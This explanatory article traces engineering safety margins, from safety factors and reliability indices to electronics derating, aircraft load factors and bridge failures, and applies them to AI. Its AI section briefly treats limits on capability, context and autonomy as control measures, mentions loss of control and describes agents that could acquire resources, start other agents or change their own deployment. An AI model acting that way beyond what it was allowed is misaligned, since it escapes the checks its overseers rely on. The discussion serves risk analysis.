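# Running AI systems below full capability as a safety margin

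## What a safety margin is, and what can be held back in an AI system

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between how people normally use something and the point at which it fails or becomes dangerous. Bridge builders leave one when they design for more traffic than they expect, and drivers leave one when they hang back from the car ahead. Engineers have put numbers on such margins since the nineteenth century. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do something that looks similar when they block some of a system's abilities, cut its conversations short, or make it wait for a person's approval before it acts. It is much less clear whether this restraint gives a measurable amount of safety, as it can for a bridge. That depends first on what the engineers' numbers mean.

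### Load, strength and the gap between them

The load on a bookshelf is the weight of the books, say 20 kg. Its strength is the most it can bear before it breaks, say 60 kg. The box it came in probably lists neither number, but it does list a rating, the greatest stress at which the maker says the product will work, say 30 kg.

The safety factor is strength divided by expected load, here 60/20, or 3. The difference between the two is 40 kg. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) reserves the term "safety margin" for differences of this kind, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight. Most people use the term more loosely, for any deliberate distance from danger. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) gives a familiar example, the rule that a driver on the highway should stay three seconds behind the next car.

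Derating means deliberately running something below its rating so that it fails less often. An owner who never puts more than 20 kg on the 30 kg shelf is derating it. A filament light bulb run at 95% of its design voltage loses about a sixth of its light and lasts roughly twice as long. Electronics engineers routinely derate parts, while aircraft designers use a safety factor, typically 1.5.

People built in safety margins before they expressed them as numbers. Hansson traces the term "safety factor" to a handbook of mechanics that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

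### What the margin has to cover

Hansson lists five sources of failure that, in standard accounts of structural mechanics, a safety factor should absorb: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. A shelf could fail for any of these reasons. Someone might stack encyclopedias on it, or the board might have a knot. The maker might have worked out what load would snap the board, but the screws pull out of the wall first. An unforeseen slow reaction between the glue and the paint might weaken the joints, or whoever put the shelf up might have misread the instructions.

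An engineer can use statistics to estimate variation in load and strength by weighing many books and breaking many boards. But failures happen when an unusually heavy load meets an unusually weak board, and an engineer learns little from a few hundred tests about the weakest board in a million. Hansson notes that experimental data often cannot distinguish between two standard distributions, the gamma and the lognormal, which nearly agree in the middle but can differ enormously in the tails.

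Wrong theories, unknown mechanisms and human mistakes are even harder to account for, because they are errors in the calculation or in the ideas behind it. Hansson finds it difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

Toxicologists are unusually explicit about which uncertainty each part of a safety factor covers. According to Clausen and Cantwell, they start from the highest dose that did no observed harm to laboratory animals. They commonly divide it by 10 because people differ from the test animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Further divisors cover short studies and incomplete data.

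### Why a factor is not a probability

A safety factor of 1.5 means that the typical strength is 1.5 times the typical load. To estimate the chance of failure, one also needs to know how much loads and strengths vary.

Suppose that strength R and load S both vary, independently of each other, and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write μR and μS for their means and σR and σS for their standard deviations, which measure scatter. The thing fails when S exceeds R, so what matters is the gap R − S. That gap is also normally distributed. Its mean is μR − μS, and because the variances of independent quantities add, its standard deviation is √(σR² + σS²). The reliability index β counts how many standard deviations separate the average gap from zero:

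β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The probability of failure is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. *The Basic Reliability Problem* (Haukaas, 2024) credits this approach to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) lists a failure probability of one in a hundred for a β of 2.33, one in a thousand for 3.09, and one in a million for 4.75.

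If the mean strength is 1.5 and the mean load is 1, the safety factor is 1.5. With 10% scatter in both, the standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.10, so β is 0.5/0.18, or 2.77, and the failure probability is about 0.3%. If the scatter in strength rises to 20%, perhaps because the supplier has become careless, the safety factor is still 1.5, but β drops to 0.5/0.316, or 1.58. The failure probability is then about 6%, twenty times as high.

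Getting back to 0.3% with the careless supplier would take a factor of about 2.3. TU Delft's *Limit State Function* gives an example with almost the same factor, a steel rod with a mean strength of 3,500 newtons and a mean load of 1,500. But in that example the load varies more than the strength, and the failure probability is about seven in a million.

| Factor (mean strength / mean load) | Scatter in strength | Scatter in load | β | Failure probability |
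|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 10% | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 10% | 1.58 | 6% |
| 2.33 | 20% | 10% | 2.79 | 0.3% |
| 2.33 (steel rod) | 10% | 20% | 4.34 | 0.0007% |

The formula assumes that load and strength are independent, but in practice they can be correlated. For example, a power line carries its heaviest current on hot afternoons, when many people run air conditioning, and the heat also lowers the current it can safely carry. Haukaas gives a version of the formula that allows for correlation. With a correlation of −0.5, the 0.3% in the table's first row becomes about 1.1%.

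### Fixed factors against probabilistic design

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor, because no single value of the factor has any engineering significance except as a marker of where a statistical distribution lies.

The best argument for this view is in the table, where the last two rows have the same safety factor but one risk is several hundred times the other. A probability of failure also applies to a stated period, which a safety factor does not, and it lets a designer trade safety against money. The Duke University notes do this by adding the cost of building to the cost of failure multiplied by the probability of failure, then looking for the lowest total.

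Experience also does little to correct fixed safety factors. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that engineers generally do not know how much reserve strength structures really have, because most never collapse. A factor could be far too generous for decades without anyone finding out.

The margin could also be too small. Clausen and Cantwell describe a hypothetical chemical that causes no observed harm in rats at 4 mg per kg of body weight. Dividing by 10, the usual factor for differences between species, gives a "safe" human dose of 0.4 mg per kg. But the statistics only place the highest harmless human dose somewhere between about 0.15 and 33 mg per kg, so the rule allows doses that the data can't show to be harmless.

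Defenders of safety factors argue that a calculated failure probability leaves out the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result could be disastrous. Lifeboats are a second barrier rather than a safety factor, but the same reasoning applies to both. A failure probability of seven in a million holds only if the model behind it is right, and for a new design the chance that the model is wrong may well be higher than that.

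This is a good reason to keep some reserve, but it gives little guidance on how much. A safety factor of 1.5 covers any surprise that adds less than half to the load or removes less than a third of the strength, whatever the cause. Larger surprises exceed the margin, and nobody knows in advance how large the unknown ones will be.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers set priorities and judge how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, however, the uncertainties are too great for it to yield an objective probability of failure, and engineers still need safety factors to guard against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

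Building codes still use simple safety factors, but base them on a calculated probability of failure where there are enough data. The Eurocodes, Europe's common rules for structural design, use partial factors, which raise the assumed load and lower the assumed strength separately. According to *Calibrating partial safety factors in line with required reliability levels* (2020), the factors for ordinary structures correspond to a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000 over fifty years. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that the targets for the codes' second generation are still under discussion. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) notes that although reliability theory should in principle handle every uncertainty, engineers still add other precautions, such as designing for robustness.

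### Safety reserves in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) asked how engineers' safety methods would apply to machine learning. Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk (known probabilities) and the uncertainty (unknown probabilities) of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Ordinary training deals only with risk, because it selects the model with the lowest average error on the available examples and relies on future cases resembling them.

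Varshney uses "safety reserves" to cover both safety factors and safety margins. Let θ stand for whatever the designer does not know, such as which population of patients a diagnostic model will be used on. Let R(h, θ) be the expected error of model h under θ, and R*(θ) the lowest error any model could achieve if the designer knew θ. The designer picks the h that minimizes the worst-case ratio, max over θ of R(h, θ)/R*(θ). Using the difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ) instead of the ratio gives a safety margin instead of a safety factor.

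Suppose the best achievable error is 3% at hospital A and 4% at hospital B. One model errs 3% of the time at A and 12% at B, so its worst ratio of actual error to best achievable error is 3. Another errs 6% of the time at both, so its worst ratio is 2. If nearly all the training data came from A, ordinary training would favor the first model. A designer who wants a reserve would choose the second and accept twice the error at A. Varshney also counts the legal idea of disparate impact as a safety factor, since it limits how far outcomes for a protected group may differ from other people's, with 4/5 as a typical bound on the ratio.

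The mathematics carries over, but the meaning changes. Varshney's ratio has no equivalent of a shelf's breaking point. It compares the error a model makes with the error it might have made. The reserve also depends on the designer listing the possible values of θ, so it cannot cover a cause that nobody thought of. Covering such causes was Hansson's main reason for having safety factors. The reserve also restricts how a model errs but does not limit how much the model can do.

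*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a growing body of work that applies other engineering practices from safety-critical industries to the most advanced AI. The main one is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

### Capability, context and autonomy

Varshney had in mind systems that make one kind of prediction, such as whether to approve a loan. Current debates are mostly about large language models, programs that can write, answer questions and produce software. Their training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across enormous amounts of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts,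 and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. This is usually a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

The same report finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computing power at the time of use. This affects how a margin is measured, because a model can do more with better tools, better instructions or more time to reason, whereas a board has roughly the same strength whoever tests it. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, and when it is weak, the measured capability is too low.

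People can hold back three things in such a system:

- **Capability** is what the system can do, or what its users can get it to do. A developer can train a smaller model, or route dangerous requests to a weaker one.
- **Context** is the text the model takes into account at one time, including the conversation so far. A developer can end every chat after a fixed number of exchanges.
- **Autonomy** is how much the system does before a person checks or approves it. A company can let an agent draft a payment and keep the sending for an employee.

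An AI system's capability and autonomy can vary separately. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks if one acts more independently, and propose a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0 the system only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools while a person confirms, at level 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints, and at level 3 it works for long periods with delegated authority. At level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. The scale only ranks systems. Level 4 is not twice level 2, so dividing one level by another does not give a safety factor.

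### Four questions to ask of any limit

The load on the shelf is the weight of the books. For an agent on a long task, the load may be the length or difficulty of the work. Where the worry is misuse or loss of control, the load is whatever the system, or somebody using it, could use against the safeguards.

What counts as strength in a safety margin depends on the risk. For an agent on a long task, the strength is the agent's own ability, so a better model widens the margin. For misuse or loss of control, it is the strength of the filters, monitors and people that keep the system in check. A better model then adds to the load, and the margin shrinks unless the safeguards improve as well.

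**How was the gap measured?** Shelf makers can measure it by loading shelves until they break. AI developers rely largely on tests before release, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Safety standards in older industries define risk by the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the emerging practices for advanced AI often do not align with such established frameworks. Without an estimate of scatter, a limit does not establish how likely failure is, just as the same factor of 1.5 went with a failure probability of 0.3% in one case and 6% in the other.

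Safety margins differ in who can change them, since a shelf's owner can ignore its load label but a builder cannot rewrite the Eurocodes. Toh and Jain describe three arrangements for deciding which limits apply to an AI system. Developers can classify their own systems, which is quick but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third arrangement, in which an independent body certifies systems against published tests. Where the developer alone decides, the company that profits from a more capable product can also shrink the margin.

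## Electronic parts run below their ratings

Electronics engineers can quantify a safety margin more easily than most other engineers can. They can buy thousands of capacitors of the same model, run a few dozen hot until they fail, and calculate how much longer the rest should last under less stress. Space agencies have based detailed rules on this idea. But the calculations are less reliable than they look in the tables, and engineers have argued about them since the 1960s.

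### From vacuum tubes to spacecraft

During the Second World War, vacuum tubes failed more often than any other component in electronic equipment. According to *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), an appendix to a US National Academies report on defence reliability, customers then began to set reliability requirements, so suppliers needed a way to estimate reliability before building anything. The first guide to making these estimates appeared in November 1956, when the tube maker RCA published formulas for component failure rates, according to the engineering blog Accendo Reliability. The US military handbook MIL-HDBK-217 adopted the approach, and defence contracts often required its use.

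Engineers had another reason to run parts below their ratings on spacecraft, since nobody can replace a capacitor on a satellite. NASA issued guidelines for tantalum capacitors in the 1970s after repeated serious problems with them. NASA's *EEE Parts Derating* describes the agency's general policy of setting one limit for each type of part and applying it to all flight equipment. Engineers who must meet a stated reliability target instead calculate the derating from MIL-HDBK-217.

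### What a derating table contains

ECSS's *Derating* (2021), a standard from the body that writes common rules for European space projects, uses the term "load ratio" for the highest permitted stress, as a percentage of the part's rating. For NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Sahu (2003), in *EEE-INST-002*, set out similar rules for 18 categories of part. Typical limits look like this:

| Part | Limit | Source |
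|---|---|---|
| Ceramic capacitor | 60% of rated voltage, in surroundings up to 110 °C | Sahu |
| Solid tantalum capacitor | 50% of rated voltage at 70 °C, 30% at 110 °C | Sahu |
| Resistor | 60% of rated power | NASA |
| Transistor and other semiconductor devices | 50% of rated power, 75% of rated voltage, 110 °C inside the device | NASA |
| Multi-pin connector | 50% of rated current, 30 °C below the maximum rated temperature | ECSS |

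A ceramic capacitor rated at 50 V may therefore carry at most 30 V, including any ripple on top of the steady voltage. A tantalum capacitor with the same rating may carry 25 V in a cool spot but only 15 V in a hot one.

ECSS explains the benefit of derating in the same terms as the reliability index. Derating lowers the typical stress, while screening out weak parts raises the typical strength and reduces its scatter. Designers need both, and ECSS forbids them to use derating to justify treating a part as higher quality than it is.

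Derating too far makes equipment bigger, heavier and more expensive, which is a serious problem on a rocket. ECSS lets designers skip derating for parts that work for less than a month, such as those that unfold a satellite's solar panels, because they have little time to age. These parts must still stay within their maximum ratings.

The limits in these tables are round numbers, based in large part on experience. Sahu credits the Goddard rules to parts specialists who had worked on many projects. To estimate how much a given limit extends a part's life, an engineer needs a law that relates stress to ageing.

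### How much life a cooler part gains

Heat speeds up many of the chemical and physical changes that wear a part out. The Arrhenius law, named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, gives the speed of such a change as

rate = A × exp(−Ea / kT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and A is a constant for the process. Ea is the activation energy, the barrier that atoms have to get over before the change can happen. It is usually given in electronvolts (eV). Cooling a part from T₁ to T₂ slows the process by a factor of

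exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)]

Suppose the activation energy is 0.7 eV and a designer cools the part from 105 °C (378.15 K) to 65 °C (338.15 K). The difference between 1/338.15 and 1/378.15 is 0.000313. Dividing by Boltzmann's constant k gives 3.63, multiplying by 0.7 gives 2.54, and exp(2.54) is 12.7. A process that would have caused the part to fail in one year at 105 °C therefore takes almost thirteen years at 65 °C.

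The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.4 eV the same cooling slows the process by a factor of only 4.3, and at 1.0 eV by a factor of 38. An error of 0.3 eV in either direction changes the result threefold.

Most parts can also fail in more than one way. Suppose that at 105 °C half the failures come from a process with an activation energy of 0.4 eV and half from one with 1.0 eV. Cooling the part to 65 °C nearly stops the second process but slows the first much less. The overall failure rate falls by a factor of 7.7, rather than the factor of 13 that the average activation energy of 0.7 eV would suggest. About 90% of the remaining failures come from the first process, so changing the material may reduce them more than adding another fan.

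### How much life a lower voltage gains

Engineers often model the effect of voltage on lifetime with an inverse power law, in which lifetime is proportional to 1/Vⁿ. The exponent n depends on the part and on how it fails. With an exponent of 3, a capacitor at 60% of its rated voltage lasts (1/0.6)³ ≈ 4.6 times as long as it would at the full rating. With an exponent of 5, it lasts about 13 times as long. The light bulb whose life doubles at 95% of its design voltage has an exponent of about 13.5.

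If the two effects are independent, an engineer can multiply them. A capacitor with an exponent of 3 and an activation energy of 0.7 eV would gain a factor of 4.6 from the lower voltage and 12.7 from the cooling, or about 58 in total. EPCI's *Capacitors voltage and temperature derating and category concepts* notes that voltage and temperature usually both speed up degradation, but to different degrees. NAVSEA (2007), the US Navy command for ships and their systems, warns that the failure rates of some capacitors do not rise linearly with stress, which makes their derating rules very complex.

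Engineers estimate the exponent and the activation energy with accelerated life tests. They run batches of parts at several high temperatures and voltages, record how long each batch lasts, and extrapolate to normal conditions. This works only if the parts fail the same way in the test as they would in service.

### The handbook and its critics

MIL-HDBK-217 turned relationships of this kind into a recipe. For a bipolar junction transistor, a common type, it gives the predicted number of failures per million hours as

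λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

The base rate λb comes from past failure data, and the other factors adjust it for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. Lowering the voltage reduces the voltage stress factor, πS, and therefore the predicted failure rate.

That rate stays constant over the part's whole life. The 1965 edition assigned 0.4 failures per million hours to every integrated circuit built on a single chip. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is then one million hours divided by 0.4, or 2.5 million hours, which is 285 years. This means that about one chip in 285 should fail each year, not that a chip should last 285 years.

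Michael Pecht and colleagues at the University of Maryland have criticised the handbook for decades. They object to its constant failure rate, because parts often fail early from manufacturing defects and later from wear. They also object that it leaves out how parts fail. It groups processes that respond differently to heat, which is the mistake behind the thirteenfold estimate above. It also covers only steady temperature, although repeated warming and cooling often does more damage. A designer who trusts the handbook could pay for extra cooling and still have solder joints crack for another reason.

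Measured reliability can differ greatly from handbook predictions. Peter and colleagues list 14 commercial and aviation products whose measured MTBF ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the prediction from MIL-HDBK-217 or a similar method. Twelve of the 14 did better than predicted, so the handbooks were mostly conservative for these products. But in a 2013 US Army survey, defence equipment did worse than predicted, with a predicted MTBF between 1.2 and 218 times what the equipment achieved. Because the errors run in both directions, no single correction could fix them.

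A 1987 test of military radios from nine vendors casts even more doubt on the handbook. Two vendors' radios had the same predicted MTBF of 2,000 hours, but one achieved 624 hours and the other 51. The best radio achieved 6,903 hours, though three others had been predicted to do better. The predictions ranked the radios somewhat correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would be a perfect match), but with only nine radios, that could easily be luck.

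Some of these gaps have little to do with the formulas for parts. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys in which parts caused only 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems. Most of the rest came from causes such as design, manufacturing, software and management. If parts cause 22% of failures, derating that prevented every part failure would still leave the other 78%.

### The defenders' reply

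Morris, one of the handbook's defenders, wrote in 1990 that it was not intended to predict reliability in the field and was not very good at doing so "in an absolute sense". Its main remaining use is comparing designs, and the radio test is weak evidence that it is useful for this.

The better argument for the handbook is that the alternative is harder to use. The critics prefer an approach called physics of failure, which models each way a part can fail from its materials, its shape and the stresses on it. This takes far more information than the handbook, which needs little beyond a parts list and the operating conditions. When engineers first proposed adding such models to the handbook, others dismissed the models as too complex and unrealistic. Peter and colleagues accept that the approach has trouble when a designer does not know how people will use the product, or when several kinds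 of failure interact.

Reformers tried to keep the handbook's simplicity and improve its data. *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience* (Nicholls, 2007) presented a successor called 217Plus, which updates its predictions with test results and field experience. Peter and colleagues object that 217Plus still relies on constant failure rates, and they want the Department of Defense to cancel the handbook outright.

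By 2015 this had not happened. The handbook was still active, although it was last revised in 1995. General Motors had banned it in 1996, and by 2011 a US Army regulation kept it out of requests for bids because its predictions could be misleading. Yet 80% of respondents to a 2008 Navy survey still used it. Peter and colleagues are not neutral, but their main point is that the handbook's failure rates are poor forecasts, and concessions by its defenders support this. A cooler part may still age more slowly, even if the handbook can't be used to predict by how much.

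### When lower stress does harm

Ceramic capacitors are an exception to the rule that less stress means a longer life. For circuits below 10 V, Sahu required several types of ceramic capacitor to be rated for at least 100 V. An older European rule allowed lower ratings in such circuits, but only if the capacitors had passed either a test at 1.5 V in hot, humid air or another approved check. Life tests normally raise the voltage to make parts fail sooner, so testing at 1.5 V makes sense only if low voltage can be harsher.

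The usual explanation is that moisture gets into a crack or pore in the insulation and helps a thin conducting path form. A higher voltage can drive enough current through the path to burn it away. At a few volts, the path remains and the capacitor leaks current.

Sahu's remedy was a 100 V capacitor, which in a 5 V circuit runs even further below its rating, at 5% of its rated voltage. Such capacitors generally have thicker insulation, which a crack is less likely to cross. The percentage in the derating table is a poor guide to this kind of failure, which depends on the actual voltage and the state of the insulation.

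Both agencies have since dropped these rules, though humidity tests remain. ECSS (2021) deleted the European rule, and *NASA-STD-8739.11 Tutorial* (Teverovsky, 2025) lists the 100 V requirement among those that NASA's successor to the Goddard rulebook omits.

Relays and switches can have a similar problem. Contacts designed for heavy currents rely on small sparks to burn off the film that forms on them. A very weak signal produces no sparks, so the film builds up and the switch may stop conducting, even though its load is a tiny fraction of its rating.

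### What made the margin measurable

Engineers can calculate derating best when they have many nearly identical parts. For the most demanding missions, Sahu requires testing at least 22 glass capacitors for 2,000 hours each, about five years of running time in total, at 125 °C and 1.5 times their rated voltage, with no failures. The same rules limit these capacitors to half their rated voltage in flight.

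Suppose the capacitors run at 65 °C, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and a voltage exponent of 3. The heat of the test then speeds up ageing 37 times and the tripled voltage 27 times, so together they make five years of testing equivalent to about 5,000 years of service, spread across all the capacitors. With an activation energy of 0.4 eV, the equivalent is only about 1,100 years.

The calculation also needs a known failure mechanism and a test that triggers it. NASA's *COTS parts reliability* warns that many military-grade parts go through long tests that do not match their use or the ways they typically fail. Rule writers have had to improvise where the evidence is missing. ECSS leaves out types of part that lack test data and a failure history, and refers designers to a specialist instead. Flores (2025), in *NASA-STD-8739.11 Tutorial*, notes that under the old Goddard rules, engineers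 derated light-emitting and light-sensing parts based on tests or used the general rule for diodes.

Under NASA's new standard, according to Teverovsky, a batch of ceramic capacitors that fails its life test can still fly at reduced stress if an analysis shows that its failure rate and useful life are acceptable for the project.

Finally, the part and its rating have to stay the same long enough for anyone to collect the data, and memory chips changed too quickly. Peter and colleagues report that when engineers applied the handbook's formula for 4-kilobit chips to new 64-kilobit ones, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds. The handbook typically took five to eight years to cover a new device, while a laptop or smartphone stays current for about two.

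## Safety factors in aircraft, bridges and the Space Shuttle

Engineers can't test hundreds of suspension bridges to failure, as they can with capacitors, so builders of large structures have relied on safety factors chosen by their predecessors and adjusted them as experience seemed to allow. Aircraft designers have used a safety factor of 1.5 since the 1930s. Bridge builders have sometimes used up their margins without noticing. NASA managers kept flying the Space Shuttle after claiming a "safety factor" for a damaged seal.

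### Where the aircraft factor came from

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to carry about five times his weight. Later designers could not build in so much spare strength, because a heavier structure leaves less capacity for fuel and passengers.

Designers express the load on an aircraft as a multiple of its weight, written as g. The wings carry 1 g in level flight and several times that when a pilot pulls out of a dive. In the 1920s American designers worked to one figure, the load at which the structure should break. They generally assumed this was twice the greatest load a pilot would probably impose, though no rule kept pilots below half the breaking load. In *Factor of Safety*, a history of US Air Force practice, Muller and Schmid (1978) describe this factor of 2 as largely an opinion based on limited data.

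Test flights soon showed that fighters could come close to their design loads. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a fighter designed for 8.5 g and recorded 7.8 g, which left a factor of 1.09. The Army Air Corps raised the design load for fighters to 12 g, and by 1930 a test pilot had reached 9 g in a fighter designed for that load, a factor of 1.33. In the same tests, the loads on the tail were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed that the tail needed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low, while another assumed a factor of 1.5 and found from the same measurements that they were about right.

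The Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tails in 1930 and for the whole structure in March 1934. Civil rules followed the same year. Engineers also began to distinguish the limit load, which is the greatest load they expect in service, from the ultimate load, which is 1.5 times as much. The structure must carry the limit load without bending permanently and the ultimate load without breaking.

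With a safety factor of 1.5, a fighter built to withstand 12 g could fly to 8 g, whereas a factor of 2 would have limited it to 6 g. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules in the 1930s and published a historical note on the factor in 1962, favoured 1.5 for this reason. Pilots were already flying to two-thirds of the design load without apparent harm, so the new factor mostly made existing practice official. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps specification, later described it as an opinion about what was representative of service flying.

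### The aluminium explanation

Many engineers have learned a neater explanation, that the factor of 1.5 comes from the properties of aluminium. Under a rising load, metal first yields, which leaves it permanently bent, and later breaks. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, give figures for 24ST, an aluminium alloy that became common in aircraft in the 1930s. It yielded at 40,000 pounds per square inch and broke at 62,000, a ratio of 1.55. A part just strong enough to survive the ultimate load would therefore start to yield at about the limit load, so the designer would need about the same amount of metal to meet either requirement.

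But the Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails when it began using 24ST. Its previous aluminium alloy, 17ST, had a ratio of 1.72, and a common aircraft steel had a ratio of about 1.3. According to both histories, the new alloy supported the choice of 1.5 but did not determine it. Shanley also thought the argument from yielding was weak, because parts under compression often fail by buckling and parts under tension usually fail at their joints.

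### Attempts to lower the factor

In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps engineering centre, seriously considered lowering the safety factor because newer alloys yielded closer to their breaking point. The factor stayed unchanged on the argument that it also allowed for uncertainties such as fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and parts thinner than the drawings specified.

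Zipay and colleagues, who are NASA engineers, reject part of this argument. They say the factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. In their view, it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, variations in the material, bad design or misdrilled holes, and a structure that survives one of these does so by luck. The disagreement matters in practice because better computer models are a reason to lower the factor if it partly covers errors of analysis, but not if it covers only unexpected loads.

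The main argument for a lower safety factor has always been that it saves weight. In a study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, structural weight varied with the factor raised to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 therefore saves about 4% of the structure's weight, and lowering it to 1.25 saves about 10%.

Zipay and colleagues use a simple model to show how lowering the safety factor raises the risk of failure. It assumes that loads follow a bell curve and that every airframe breaks at exactly its ultimate load. Suppose the curve is centred on zero and the limit load is three standard deviations out. With a factor of 1.5, the structure breaks only if the load reaches 4.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. The probability is about 13 in a million with a factor of 1.4 and about 88 in a million with 1.25. Lowering the factor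 from 1.5 to 1.4 saves 4% of weight and makes failure four times as likely, while lowering it to 1.25 saves 10% and makes failure 26 times as likely.

In 1959, the US armed services accepted a safety factor of 1.25 for missiles, which carry no crew. The factor of 1.4 came from a study of the booster for the X-20, a crewed spaceplane that the Air Force cancelled before it flew. The engineers intended 1.4 only for that booster, and only together with a separate factor of 1.1 against yielding. NASA adopted the 1.4 and often dropped the 1.1, but it added other protections, such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit loads during ascent.

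US law still requires a safety factor of 1.5 for airliners. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) sets a minimum of 1.4 for metal structures on both crewed and robotic spacecraft. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, propose separate factors for load and strength, much like those in building codes. Despite decades of such proposals, the single factor remains in use.

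Pilots and weather sometimes push aircraft past the limit load. Large airliners usually have a limit load of 2.5 g and so an ultimate load of 3.75 g. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board felt up to 5 g, but the aircraft held together and landed. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in a gust far above its design limit.

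Expected loads can also change after an aircraft has been designed. A design handbook on the website of AFGROW, software that predicts how cracks grow in metal, traces the US Air Force's structural integrity programme to the B-47 bomber. Its maximum weight grew from 125,000 pounds in the first production model to 206,700 in a later one. Crews also began to throw bombs from a steep climb, which put new strains on the wings. Changes like these can use up a safety margin without anyone deciding to reduce it.

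### The wire fraud at the Brooklyn Bridge

John Roebling planned the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge with a safety factor of 6. In 1878 the bridge's engineers discovered that the wire contractor, J. Lloyd Haigh, had been supplying wire that had failed inspection. Inspectors approved good wire at Haigh's works, but his men swapped it for rejected wire on the way to the bridge, then took the good wire back to be approved again.

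By then workers had spun the bad wire into the cables and could not remove it. Washington Roebling calculated that the cables were still about five times as strong as they needed to be, though some accounts say four. He made Haigh pay for about 150 extra wires in each cable, an increase of roughly 3%. The bridge opened in 1883 and still hangs from those cables.

John Roebling could not have calculated the probability of this fraud, but the spare strength covered it. A smaller safety factor might not have been enough. A fall from 6 to 5 is a loss of one-sixth, which would reduce a factor of 1.5 to 1.25. A fall from 6 to 4 is a loss of one-third, which would reduce it to 1 and leave no margin.

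### How success wears a margin down

Roebling had studied the collapses of earlier suspension bridges and added diagonal stays to his own to stop them moving in the wind. The engineer Henry Petroski writes in American Scientist (2004) that twentieth-century designers left out the stays because they considered them redundant. During the 1930s they also made suspension bridges narrower and shallower. Several began to move unexpectedly, and in 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

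In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker argued that several famous bridge collapses had followed the same course. Designers started cautiously with a new type of bridge. As it succeeded they made it longer or lighter, and over the years they forgot the assumptions behind their methods. Eventually a designer "simply extended the design method once too often", and a force too small to matter in the early bridges became large enough to destroy the new one.

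They also noticed that the collapses came about thirty years apart:

| Bridge | Year of collapse | Years since the previous one | What the designers had misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | – | The behaviour of trussed cast-iron girders |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 | The force of the wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 | The weight of a record span |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 | Movement in the wind |
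| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 | The stability of thin steel boxes |

Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be about one professional generation, so the engineers who remembered a method's limits would have retired by the time their successors exceeded those limits. They admitted that the spacing might be a coincidence.

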